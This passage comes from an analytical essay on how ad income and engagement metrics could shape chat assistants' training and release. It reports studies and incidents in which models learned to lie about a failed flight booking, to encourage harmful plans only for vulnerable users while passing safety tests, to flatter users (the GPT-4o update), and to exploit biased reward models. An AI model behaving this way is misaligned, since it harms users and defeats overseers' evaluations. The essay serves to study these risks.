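A third component, the evaluator, is used only offline, to score each set of ads for relevance to the conversation and for variety. These scores are the rewards used to train the orchestrator. The researchers then run the improved orchestrator ten times on each training conversation, and use the evaluator's labels of relevant and irrelevant ads to train a model that ranks ads. After three rounds, relevance was 82% higher and variety 63% higher than with Microsoft's existing system. However, the same evaluator supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from the system learning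 that evaluator's biases.

In a 20-day live test in Copilot, the new system increased RPM by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. Zuo and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and they don't report whether users came back less often, complained or trusted the answers less. The missing user data is a serious omission because the system's designers describe it as favouring the user's experience, and the rise in coverage means many more ads.

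They also don't say what the "mille" in RPM is a thousand of. If it is a thousand turns, and coverage is the share of turns with ads, income per turn rose by 22% across all turns but fell by 30% across turns with ads (1.22 ÷ 1.74 = 0.70). The added ads would then be worth less than the old ones. If RPM means income per thousand ads shown, and the number of ads rose in line with coverage, total income more than doubled (1.22 × 1.74 = 2.12).

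The evaluator's two scores don't include revenue, but revenue is one of the two results Microsoft reports from the live test. This concerns the ad system, where a revenue target would be unsurprising, and isn't evidence about how Microsoft trains Copilot's answer model.

### The reply affects whether there is an ad

Microsoft's gate reads both the user's message and the assistant's reply. It is designed to allow an ad when the user is planning a purchase or the reply brings up concrete options. The answer model's replies can therefore affect Microsoft's income even if ads never influence those replies.

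One good answer to the question about wine on a wool rug explains how to blot the stain with cold water and diluted white vinegar. Another names two enzyme cleaners and suggests a professional service for an expensive rug. The user's question is the same, but the gate is more likely to allow an ad with the second answer.

Annotators can label a turn unsuitable for an ad even when the assistant names products. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for a child-friendly camping resort near Newton, Massachusetts, and the assistant recommends specific campgrounds with links. The annotators labelled the turn unsuitable because they judged that the user was looking for information. This label fits poorly with the gate's stated purpose and shows that the boundary is unclear even to people with written guidelines. Zuo and colleagues don't report how often a different reply to the same message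 would change the gate's decision. Microsoft could measure this by keeping the user's messages fixed and swapping the replies.

Another case shows how a closing offer can lead to an ad. After comparing the Honda Pilot and the Toyota Grand Highlander, the assistant offered to break the comparison down by family use and towing. The user answered "Yes please do", the assistant continued, and the orchestrator then searched for ads for both cars. The offer produced another turn on a topic that advertisers pay for, though nothing suggests that Copilot made it to create room for ads. The researchers include the exchange to show how training improved the search queries.

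Google also says it uses the generated answer as well as the query to select ads for AI Overviews, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI does the same. Its orchestrator analyses the conversation, which would normally include the assistant's earlier replies, but ads can arrive while the current reply is still in progress, so the orchestrator may choose an ad without having processed that reply. Even so, an earlier reply that introduced a product could affect the ads shown beside later replies.

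### What a turn earns

The income from ads in a chat depends on five factors:

ad income per day = users × turns per user × eligible share × fill rate × (CPM ÷ 1,000).

An eligible turn is one that the ad system classifies as suitable for an ad, and the fill rate is the share of eligible turns that receive one. For example, if 1,000 users have 8 turns each per day, 20% of turns are eligible, and the fill rate is 25%, then 1,600 of the 8,000 turns are eligible and 400 carry an ad. At a CPM of $25, or 2.5 cents per ad, the ads earn $10 a day, which averages $0.00125 across all 8,000 turns.

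These figures, none of which comes from a company, amount to $3.65 a year per daily user. That is probably not too low, since OpenAI's August pace came to less than a dollar per weekly user, though many weekly users don't chat every day.

If each user has one more turn, income rises to $11.25. If the eligible share rises from 20% to 25% instead, income rises to $12.50. The gap in profit is larger than the gap in income, because the extra turn also costs money to serve. The table adds two invented costs for serving a turn. The real cost varies with the model, the length of the reply and the amount of reasoning.

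| Change | Ad income per day | Profit if a turn costs $0.001 | Profit if a turn costs $0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $2.00 | −$6.00 |
| 9 turns per user instead of 8 | $11.25 | $2.25 | −$6.75 |
| 25% of turns eligible instead of 20% | $12.50 | $4.50 | −$3.50 |

Longer chats raise profit only if a turn costs less than the $0.00125 it earns. An extra turn per user adds 25 cents a day to profit at the lower cost and subtracts 75 cents at the higher cost. Raising the eligible share adds $2.50 a day at either cost. A company with expensive replies may have no direct reason to lengthen conversations, but it still gains if its assistant mentions things that people can buy, and message counts alone would not show that change.

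Revenue per turn also varies between conversations. Suppose 60% of turns in conversations like the car comparison are eligible. With the same fill rate and CPM, each turn would earn $0.00375 on average, which covers even the higher cost. The incentive would then be to prolong conversations about purchases and keep the others short.

The arithmetic also assumes that advertisers will buy the extra ad space, which hasn't always been true of ChatGPT. If their budgets only cover 400 ads a day, a ninth turn earns nothing and the fill rate falls to 22%. But four of seven advertising executives who spoke to Digiday had seen more ads served over the previous six weeks. They described a user getting an ad with an answer, then another after a follow-up question. One agency representative said fill rates had risen by as much as 30% to 50% since launch.

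OpenAI can also raise the income from each turn by selling more ad space in it. It has begun testing placements that show several advertisers at once, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. For ads billed by the click, income also depends on how many people click. At $4 a click, about six clicks per thousand displays would match the assumed $25 CPM. A reply that leaves the user more ready to buy could raise the click rate without adding a turn or an ad.

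### What an extra message from a subscriber is worth

A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber chats. Monthly profit from one person is

with a subscription: fee − (turns × cost per turn);

with ads: turns × (ad income per turn − cost per turn).

With a $20 monthly fee, 240 turns a month, a cost of $0.001 per turn, and the same ad income as before, a subscriber brings in a monthly profit of $19.76 and a user who sees ads brings in 6 cents. The company therefore gains far more from retaining the subscriber. One extra turn a day lowers the monthly profit from a subscriber by 3 cents and raises the profit from a user who sees ads by 0.75 cents.

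Ads therefore appear to reward heavy use and subscriptions to discourage it, but people who use a product more may also be more likely to keep paying for it. Three cents is 0.15% of $20, so if the extra daily turn raised the chance of renewal by 0.2 percentage points, the company would gain more from renewals than from ads. No data here show whether an extra turn has that effect. With a subscription, the company isn't paid for each message, but it could still have a strong reason to encourage longer chats if it believed they kept people subscribed.

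A subscription company, however, benefits only if users keep paying, and those who find the assistant tiresome can cancel. Ads can earn money from a message even if the user later considers it a waste of time. Users who dislike the ads or the conversation may leave, but on these figures the company loses little when one does.

### When the same company sells both

Most companies that sell ads in chats also sell subscriptions, and decisions about one affect the other. Ji and colleagues model a company without competitors that offers several plans. Each plan has a quality q, an advertising intensity α from 0 to 1, and a price T. Quality can mean a better model, more reasoning or a larger message allowance, and each increase costs more than the last. Better service makes the ads more valuable, but ads reduce the quality that users effectively receive, because people may trust the answers less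 or withhold personal details. The researchers cite a survey of 1,000 American AI assistant users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization.

Users differ in how much they value quality, which the model represents by a number θ from 0 to 1. The company can't see this number, so if it improves a cheap plan, people who would have paid for an expensive one may switch down. A user's "virtual value" takes account of this loss:

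v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ).

Here F(θ) is the share of users whose valuation is θ or less, and f(θ) measures how densely users cluster at that valuation. If valuations are spread evenly, this simplifies to v(θ) = 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of users. If the company earns only from subscriptions, it offers that half no useful service, although they would value it. Ad income can make it profitable to serve some of them.

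When a company offers plans with some ads alongside plans without any, the middle plans become worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Premium subscribers then have less reason to downgrade, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Some users on plans with full advertising gain, while those on partly advertised and ad-free plans lose.

A limit on advertising can therefore help consumers more than either a ban or no limit. A ban removes income that pays for service to people who would otherwise get none, while unlimited ads make that service less useful. In the model, cheaper computing also leads the company to improve its service and show fewer ads to some users. Its total ad income can still rise if the remaining ads become valuable enough. In the simpler arithmetic above, cheaper computing lowers the cost of a turn, which makes more of the longer conversations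 profitable.

These results depend on the assumption that better service makes advertising more valuable. Ji and colleagues base this assumption on how Google and Microsoft describe their ads, and acknowledge that existing studies don't directly measure the effect. The assumption is plausible when a detailed answer helps the ad system find a suitable product. But the model combines capability, reasoning and message allowances into one measure of quality. It has no separate measure for an assistant that withholds the warning about wine stains to prompt another question, which would make the service worse and use up an extra message.

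## By what routes could revenue reach what the model is trained to do?

An assistant will learn to leave the warning about wine stains out of its first answer only if something in its development favours replies without it. Ad prices can't do this by themselves, because the answer model isn't given the company's accounts. Revenue would have to affect the model's scores in training, its training data, or people's decisions about what to ship and what to work on. There are six plausible routes, and any of them could make closing offers like the one on the rug answer more common.

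| Route | How the closing offer could spread |
|---|---|
| A term in the reward | Replies score higher in training if they are likely to bring clicks, income or another message |
| User feedback | Users show more approval of replies with offers, and a reward model learns to predict this |
| Release selection | The candidate that makes more offers wins an A/B test on retention or income |
| Product settings | Staff add a line to the system prompt because it raised use in a test |
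| Shared data or weights | Ad clicks serve as training labels for the answer model, or it starts from a model tuned for ads |
| Company targets | Work on follow-up suggestions gets more staff than work on complete first answers |

Meta's researchers have published accounts of engagement influencing the training of live chat models through several of these routes. The public examples of ad income influencing training are research prototypes and models that do only advertising work.

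### A term in the reward

The most direct route is to add expected revenue to the score a reply receives in reinforcement learning. The company would need records that link ad clicks or purchases to particular replies, and it would have to decide to use them.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, show how this could work. The researchers, from the Alibaba group that runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, train a model to write ads into its replies. For each reply they add up, over all the candidate ads,

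bid × predicted click rate,

and subtract a penalty if the reply breaks the rules for inserting ads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carpet cleaner bids $3 a click and 4% of readers would click on its name in the rug answer. A reply that recommends the cleaner scores 0.12. A reply that explains how to use cold water and vinegar, and names no company, scores zero however good the advice is.

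Zhao and colleagues train the model in repeated rounds. The current model answers users, and the system records which ads they click. A second model learns from these records to predict clicks. The answer model then writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the one with the highest predicted click score more likely and the clearly worse ones less likely. The updated model answers users in the next round. The reward doesn't measure whether a reply helped the user. The method protects quality indirectly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Zhao and colleagues tested it in a simulation, with language models in place of users.

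A model can also learn to place ads by imitation. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 58,999 replies with ads written into them. Language models wrote 58,376 of these, and the rest came from sponsored passages in YouTube videos. The researchers trained a model on 10,014 of the better replies and tested it on 100 new cases. Its score for relevance to the user's question rose from 59% to 85% of the maximum, and its score for making users want to click rose from 54% to 67%.

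Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interests of users and advertisers need not conflict. But the untrained model in this comparison also had to include an ad in every reply, so the gains show that a model can learn to insert ads less clumsily. They don't show how the trained model's replies compare with ad-free ones. One of the four techniques the researchers identified is to find the emotion behind a question and present the product as relief.

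*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not change the answer model's training. It finds the units inside the model, called neurons, whose activity makes the model more likely to name a certain brand. Advertisers pay according to how many of these neurons the system amplifies while the model writes. The platform sets prices to maximize its revenue plus a weighted score for reply quality. A company using this method could truthfully say that ad income played no part in training the answer model, even though advertisers were influencing its words.

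*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model first writes a reply without ads. An auction then places finished, labelled ads between the reply's passages without changing its sentences, so advertisers cannot buy words in the answer. But each additional passage creates another place for an ad, so a company that also trained or selected its model based on income would still have a reason to favour long replies.

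OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT are separate from the answers and don't influence them. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that uses auctions to place sponsored content in the text of its replies.

Meta, however, has described an engagement term in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase breadth, which is how often users engaged at all during a test, and depth, which is how much the users who engaged did so.

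Neither figure is available when the model writes a reply in training, so the team trained reward models as substitutes. The main one learned from annotators' choices of the more engaging reply in each pair. The report does not describe ad income as part of the reward, and it distinguishes these characters, which people use for entertainment and company, from assistants meant to be useful. Still, it shows that a large advertising company has trained a chat model for engagement.

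### Why a small bonus can produce a strong habit

An engagement term could have a large effect even if it made up a small part of the reward. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its original behaviour. Training then maximizes

average reward − b × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their probabilities for the possible replies are. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

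π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × exp(reward ÷ b).

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Zhao and colleagues use the same result to analyze advertisers' bids.

To see where it comes from, divide the replies into those with a closing offer and those without, and assume that they are otherwise equally good. Let p₀ be the share with an offer before training and p the share afterwards, and let d be the bonus for making the offer. Training maximizes

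d × p − b × [p ln(p ÷ p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p₀))].

At the maximum, a slightly larger p would gain as much in bonus as it lost to the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p ÷ (1 − p) = [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] × exp(d ÷ b).

The left side is the odds of an offer after training. With a bonus of 0.2 and b = 0.05, training multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. If 10% of replies contained an offer before training, the odds were 1 to 9. Training raises them to about 6 to 1, so about 86% of replies now contain an offer.

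| Bonus for the habit | Share of replies if b = 0.05 | Share of replies if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 45% |

A bonus of 0.2 could come from a preference that hardly anyone would notice. Many reward models, including the one Nie and colleagues use, learn from comparisons on the assumption that the probability of preferring one reply to another is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−difference in score)). With a difference of 0.2, annotators would choose the reply with the offer 55 times out of 100. If the developer then used those scores unchanged with b = 0.05, the model would learn to make the offer in six replies out of seven.

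Developers can rescale the scores and choose b, so these numbers are only illustrative. The formula also describes the end point of training, and real training often stops well short of it. A bonus seldom applies equally to every conversation. If users dislike offers after a short factual question, a good reward model will give responses with offers a lower score there.

### Feedback that comes from users

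Engagement can influence training without being a stated goal if a company rewards signs that users liked a reply. This would favour use or income if people who give those signs also chat more or return more often. OpenAI says one of ChatGPT's reward signals is whether users like an answer. Meta's researchers have explained how they chose such a signal for Meta AI.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that users can attach to replies as a training signal. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Other possible signals included whether a user continued the conversation or came back the next day. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A first-day share of hearts that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week.

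The link between hearts and retention is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a product may both give more hearts and return more often. But the team checked hearts against retention before training began, so retention influenced what the model was trained to do. The objectives were helpfulness, safety and hearts, and a reader could not tell from that list that the team had made this check.

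The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the assistant, and tested all three on real users. The versions with more weight on hearts got more of them, but also said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% with no weight, 2.0% at 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.3. At 0.3, the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

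We can use these figures to roughly check the formula. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 multiplied the odds of a "bye" by 2.8. If the bonus grew in proportion to the weight, a weight of 0.3 would multiply the odds by 2.8 cubed, and about 14% of replies would contain the word. The actual figure was 2.8%. The gap could exist because Han and colleagues picked the best of only four replies at each step, because they trained each objective on its own set of prompts, or because a goodbye earns a heart only in some conversations. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a small bias can grow than for predicting how much it will grow.

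Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them. Users tend to give a heart when a conversation is ending, so the model learned to end conversations. Training on this signal would have made offers like the one that closes the rug answer rarer, even though the team had chosen it partly because it was linked to retention. A company that wanted longer chats would have to choose its feedback signal more carefully, and a different signal could lengthen chats by accident even if the company didn't want that.

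Nie and colleagues tried a more direct signal of longer chats by training a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes of a reply. Its predictions were a poor target for reinforcement learning, because models that predict user behaviour have biases that the model writing the replies can exploit. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to score flattery highly.

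The team still used the prediction to choose training examples. Its models wrote several replies to a real user's message, and a scoring system picked the best, using the predicted chance of another message as one of its scores. The chat model then learned to imitate the chosen reply. Engagement therefore influenced the model's training through the choice of examples, even though the team had rejected this signal as a direct reward.

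A company that knows its average ad income per turn could turn such a prediction into a revenue figure by multiplying the two. No public document shows a company doing this with an assistant. Han and colleagues published their work in July 2025, before Meta began using chats with its assistant to target ads.

### Release selection

A company can select for a habit through A/B tests even if no reward favours it. This can happen only if the candidate models differ in the habit, the habit correlates with the measured result, and the company gives weight to that result when choosing between them. The staff who choose may not know about the habit, only that one version did better.

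Suppose a company tests ten versions and ships the one with the highest retention. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. Now suppose that closing offers have a correlation of 0.3 with retention, which means that retention accounts for only 9% of the variation in offers between versions. The winner will then on average make more offers than the other candidates by

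0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.46 standard deviations.

If the next ten candidates vary in the same way around this winner, the gain repeats, and after six releases the total is about 2.8 standard deviations. The effect on users depends on how much the candidates differ. If the standard deviation is three percentage points, an assistant that initially made an offer in 20% of its replies would make one in about 28% after six releases.

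The calculation assumes normal distributions, fresh variation in every round and no pressure in the other direction. It also assumes that retention alone decides the winner and that the test measures retention exactly. If half of the variation in the test results were chance, six releases would shift the habit by about 2.0 standard deviations. With exact measurements but only two candidates per round, the shift would be about 1.0. A company that chose mainly on safety and correctness, and used retention only to break ties, would see a smaller shift than that.

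Meta's character models went through this kind of selection. After the public launch in July 2024, Nie and colleagues tested eight new versions for a week each, usually sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the existing one. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Each test compared a new version with the old one, so the calculation for two candidates fits these tests more closely.

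The tests also influenced how the team trained its models. In one, a new reinforcement learning algorithm increased breadth by 1.5%, and the team adopted it. In another, training on conversations from the latest model instead of older ones increased depth by 10.6%. A team can therefore choose a training method because it raises engagement, even if the reward used in training doesn't include engagement.

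The same project shows pressure in the other direction. Emojis became much more common in the eleventh and twelfth versions. The team was counting them, decided there were too many, and changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data to reduce them. The other traits the team lists as most important include length, preachiness and stock phrases. A closing offer in standard wording might count as a stock phrase, but closing questions are not on the list. The assumption of no counter-pressure is most realistic for habits that nobody is counting.

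OpenAI also looks at usage in its A/B tests before a release. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying Statsig, which makes software for such tests, for about $1.1 billion in stock. OpenAI was already a customer. The software assigns users to different versions of a product, compares what they do and turns features on for chosen groups.

The purchase lets OpenAI run more tests. In the calculation above, that could mean more candidates in each round and less noise in the results, both of which make selection stronger. But the software works with whatever measure its users choose, so the purchase is not evidence that OpenAI selects its models on retention or ad income. OpenAI could, for example, use the software to detect and reject a new version that makes people chat longer without solving their problems.

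### Product settings

A product team can change the system prompt, the assistant's memory or the buttons that suggest a next question without retraining the model. Revenue can influence these changes if the team has the authority to make them and a measure of success that rises with use or income. Each change takes little time, so the team can try many and keep those that raise the measure.

Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which advertisers paid for openly, are the clearest public case of revenue in such a setting. Unpaid suggestions could also raise revenue if the team kept the wordings that led to the most ad-eligible turns. Memory could help too, because an assistant that knows a user's plans is harder to leave and an ad system can use the same information. These possibilities are inferences from how the products work.

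Developers used engagement to evaluate picture-sending by Meta's characters. When users could ask a character for a picture, breadth rose by 1.7%. In the next version, the character could also send pictures unprompted when it judged that they would enrich the chat, and breadth rose by another 2.1%, partly because of other improvements. Nie and colleagues trained the model to make this choice, but adding the feature was a product decision.

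A setting can also affect training later, if the company trains on its users' conversations. Language models tend to continue in the style of earlier turns. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the researchers attribute to the emojis in the conversations used as prompts.

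Closing offers could persist in the same way. If a line in the system prompt leads a model to make these offers for a few months, many conversations from those months will contain them. A model trained on those conversations may keep making offers after the company deletes the line.

### Shared data or weights

Companies already use advertising results to train language models for advertising work. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that writes ads for Facebook and learned from the click rates of real ads. The researchers first trained a reward model to predict which of two ads would do better. It was right about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which they considered good enough to train on. They also had to penalize length, because the ad-writing model tended to write longer text.

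*AdNanny* (2026) describes one language model that does many kinds of background work for an ad business, such as labelling data and writing search queries. Its reward depends on how well other ad models perform when they use its output. Microsoft's ad system for Copilot uses narrower rewards, for relevance and variety. But Zuo and colleagues define the evaluator that supplies these rewards as a component that can also represent advertisers and publishers, so a revenue score would fit the existing design.

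All three are separate from the models that answer users. Ad results could reach an answer model if its developers used ad clicks as labels for good replies, or if they built it from the weights of a model already trained on ads. Developers might be tempted to use clicks because a company that sells ads already collects many of them, while reactions such as hearts are rare. But a click on an ad beside the rug answer could mean that the answer was useful, or that it was so incomplete that the user went to look for a professional.

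The effect of shared weights is harder to predict. Training a model to write ads that people click could make it more promotional in ordinary conversation, or later training as an assistant could remove that tendency. *AdNanny* and the work on Facebook's ads were designed to improve advertising, not to answer this question.

Meta has what it would need to let ad revenue influence its assistant's training. It has trained a version of the assistant on users' reactions, it uses chats with the assistant to choose ads, and its privacy policy lets it use the chats to improve its products. No public evidence shows that Meta has used ad clicks to train the assistant.

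### Company targets

Even if no revenue figure enters any dataset, reward or test, managers can still decide what people work on by what earns money. One team might want to make first answers complete, so that fewer people need to write again. Another might want to improve suggested follow-ups. If the company's main target is ad income, the second team will get staff and computing power more easily. Its engineers could then train the model with the sole aim of improving its suggestions, and the assistant would still change in ways that bring in more money.

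This route requires a target that depends on use or income and affects budgets or promotions. OpenAI has announced a target for its ad income, and Meta has announced one for engagement with its assistant. The stated goal of Nie and colleagues' project was, from the start, to increase engagement, and Meta assigned enough people to it to produce 15 versions. No public document shows how OpenAI's ad target affects the staffing of the teams that train ChatGPT.

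In its best-known decision of this kind, the "code red" of December 2025, OpenAI put work on the chatbot ahead of work on ads. But advertising was then a plan with no revenue, and postponing a business that brings in $1 billion a year would cost more.

Company targets are probably the hardest of these influences to rule out, because they leave no trace in the training code and can work without the company hiding anything. They are also the least specific to advertising, since a company that sells only subscriptions sets growth targets too.

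## What happens to models trained or selected on engagement?

Most public evidence on this question predates ads in ChatGPT. It concerns models that companies or researchers rewarded for approval, use or sales, so it applies to an assistant with ads only if ad income leads the company to reward the same things.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people chatting

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. People use it for entertainment, and the company openly tries to keep them chatting. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way of doing this.

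The researchers' chatbot was GPT-J, a small language model that they had trained further on novels. It wrote four replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. The reward model learned from what users had done in earlier chats, so nobody had to judge replies by hand. One version predicted whether the user would write again, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both. The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

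| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding retries barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as predicting the next message did. People usually retry, or ask for a new reply, because they dislike the one they got, so this version was probably learning to avoid bad replies.

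The choice between the two single predictions could depend on how a company earns money. If people still active on day 30 held as many conversations as they would have otherwise, predicting the next message raised the number of messages that day by about 39% (1.121 × 1.236), and avoiding retries raised it by about 29% (1.247 × 1.036). A company that earns money from every turn would ship the version that predicts the next message, while one that sells subscriptions would ship the version that avoids retries. Both companies would do better with the combined version.

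In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70%. Each tenfold increase in the chat records used to train the reward model added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, more than twice as much as a tenfold increase in the reward model's size. Companies with many users therefore have an advantage in lengthening conversations this way.

The method is limited because it only chooses among replies that the chatbot would write anyway. Suppose 10% of those replies end with an offer of more help and the reward model always scores those highest. The user sees an offer whenever at least one of the four replies contains one, which is about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Training the chatbot on the same scores could raise that share well above 34%. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot next, and Nie and colleagues later did something similar with Meta's characters.

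Few published experiments of this kind involve so many real people. But the paper doesn't report whether the longer chats were good or bad for them, and the draft leaves some results blank. GPT-J was also far weaker than today's assistants. People who open a companion app want a conversation, whereas someone asking how to get wine out of a rug mostly wants to finish quickly.

### Models that mistreat only a few users

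Training can change a model much more than choosing among its replies can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback over several rounds of conversations. Other language models played the users.

The researchers chose situations where a harmful reply might please the user. In one, the user wants to book a flight but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a thumbs down if the assistant admits it. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In therapy-style chats, users wanted approval for things like drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to try something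 harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

The original model did little of this, and the new behaviors appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy chats with a mixed population. Most users came across as independent and preferred sound advice. A few seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot and still rewarded encouragement. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. It could do this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

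A little arithmetic shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose that encouragement scores 1 point more than sound advice with vulnerable users and 1 point less with the rest, and let v be the share of users who are vulnerable. If a model encourages everyone, its average score changes by

v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1,

which is a gain only if more than half of users are vulnerable. A model that can tell the groups apart encourages only the vulnerable users and gains v, which is positive however small the group is. The exponential formula for the end point of training gives the same answer. It applies to each prompt separately, so the size of the group drops out. A smaller group does give the model fewer examples to learn from, but 2% was enough in this experiment.

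An assistant with this habit could give the rug owner a complete answer and behave badly only with people who reward it, so ordinary tests could easily miss the bad behavior. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for flattery and toxic language and often found no change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model that had learned to encourage drug use scored the same as the original model.

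The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the flight-booking case the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter didn't catch.

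The main weakness of the work is that all the users were simulated. They rate responses consistently, while real users rarely react at all, as the scarcity of hearts on Meta AI showed. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. It seems plausible that some people would reward an assistant for confirming their views, but less plausible that they would act like the simulated users who try smoking and then rate the assistant more highly because they enjoyed it.

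The experiment also provides little evidence about rewards that arrive later, such as a return visit the following week. The team tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm than it did with one or two steps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

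The update combined many small changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.1 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.06 lower overall (−0.09 + 0.03). If the main signal's weight falls to 70%, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher (−0.07 + 0.09). If 10% of replies were flattering before training and b = 0.05 in the earlier formula, the share after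 training is about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second. Flattery becomes more common in the second case even though its score on each signal is unchanged and the main signal still has most of the weight.

Several checks could have stopped the release. The update did well on OpenAI's test sets, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The A/B test was also favourable, and the expert testers' doubts were more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to release the update.

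The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best-documented case of approval changing a deployed assistant, and it involves two of the six routes: user feedback entered the reward, and a favourable A/B test helped the resulting model get released. It is weaker evidence of how much each change contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares the released model with one trained without the thumbs signal. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so ad income can't have been the cause.

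OpenAI said afterwards that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when it collects and uses feedback.

That promise is hard to carry out. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that the outcomes people care about, such as less regret or progress towards a goal, may only appear weeks later, and companies rarely observe them. Training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Return visits are much easier to count than regrets, so a company that tries to reward long-term satisfaction could end up rewarding retention. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Their position paper includes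 no experiment of its own and doesn't show that such a mode would work.

### What employees told the press about return visits

OpenAI says little in its two accounts about how it measures use. Two newspaper investigations in late 2025 give more detail, much of it from unnamed employees.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Engineers made many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update and narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

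The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected. One member said HH felt off, and the reporters describe it as too flattering and too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's own accounts leave out the complaint about prolonging conversations, which matters more for advertising than the one about flattery. If the reporting is right, OpenAI counted return visits in HH's favour when choosing which model to release, and HH also tried to prolong chats. The reporting doesn't show how much weight return visits had compared with users' stated preferences.

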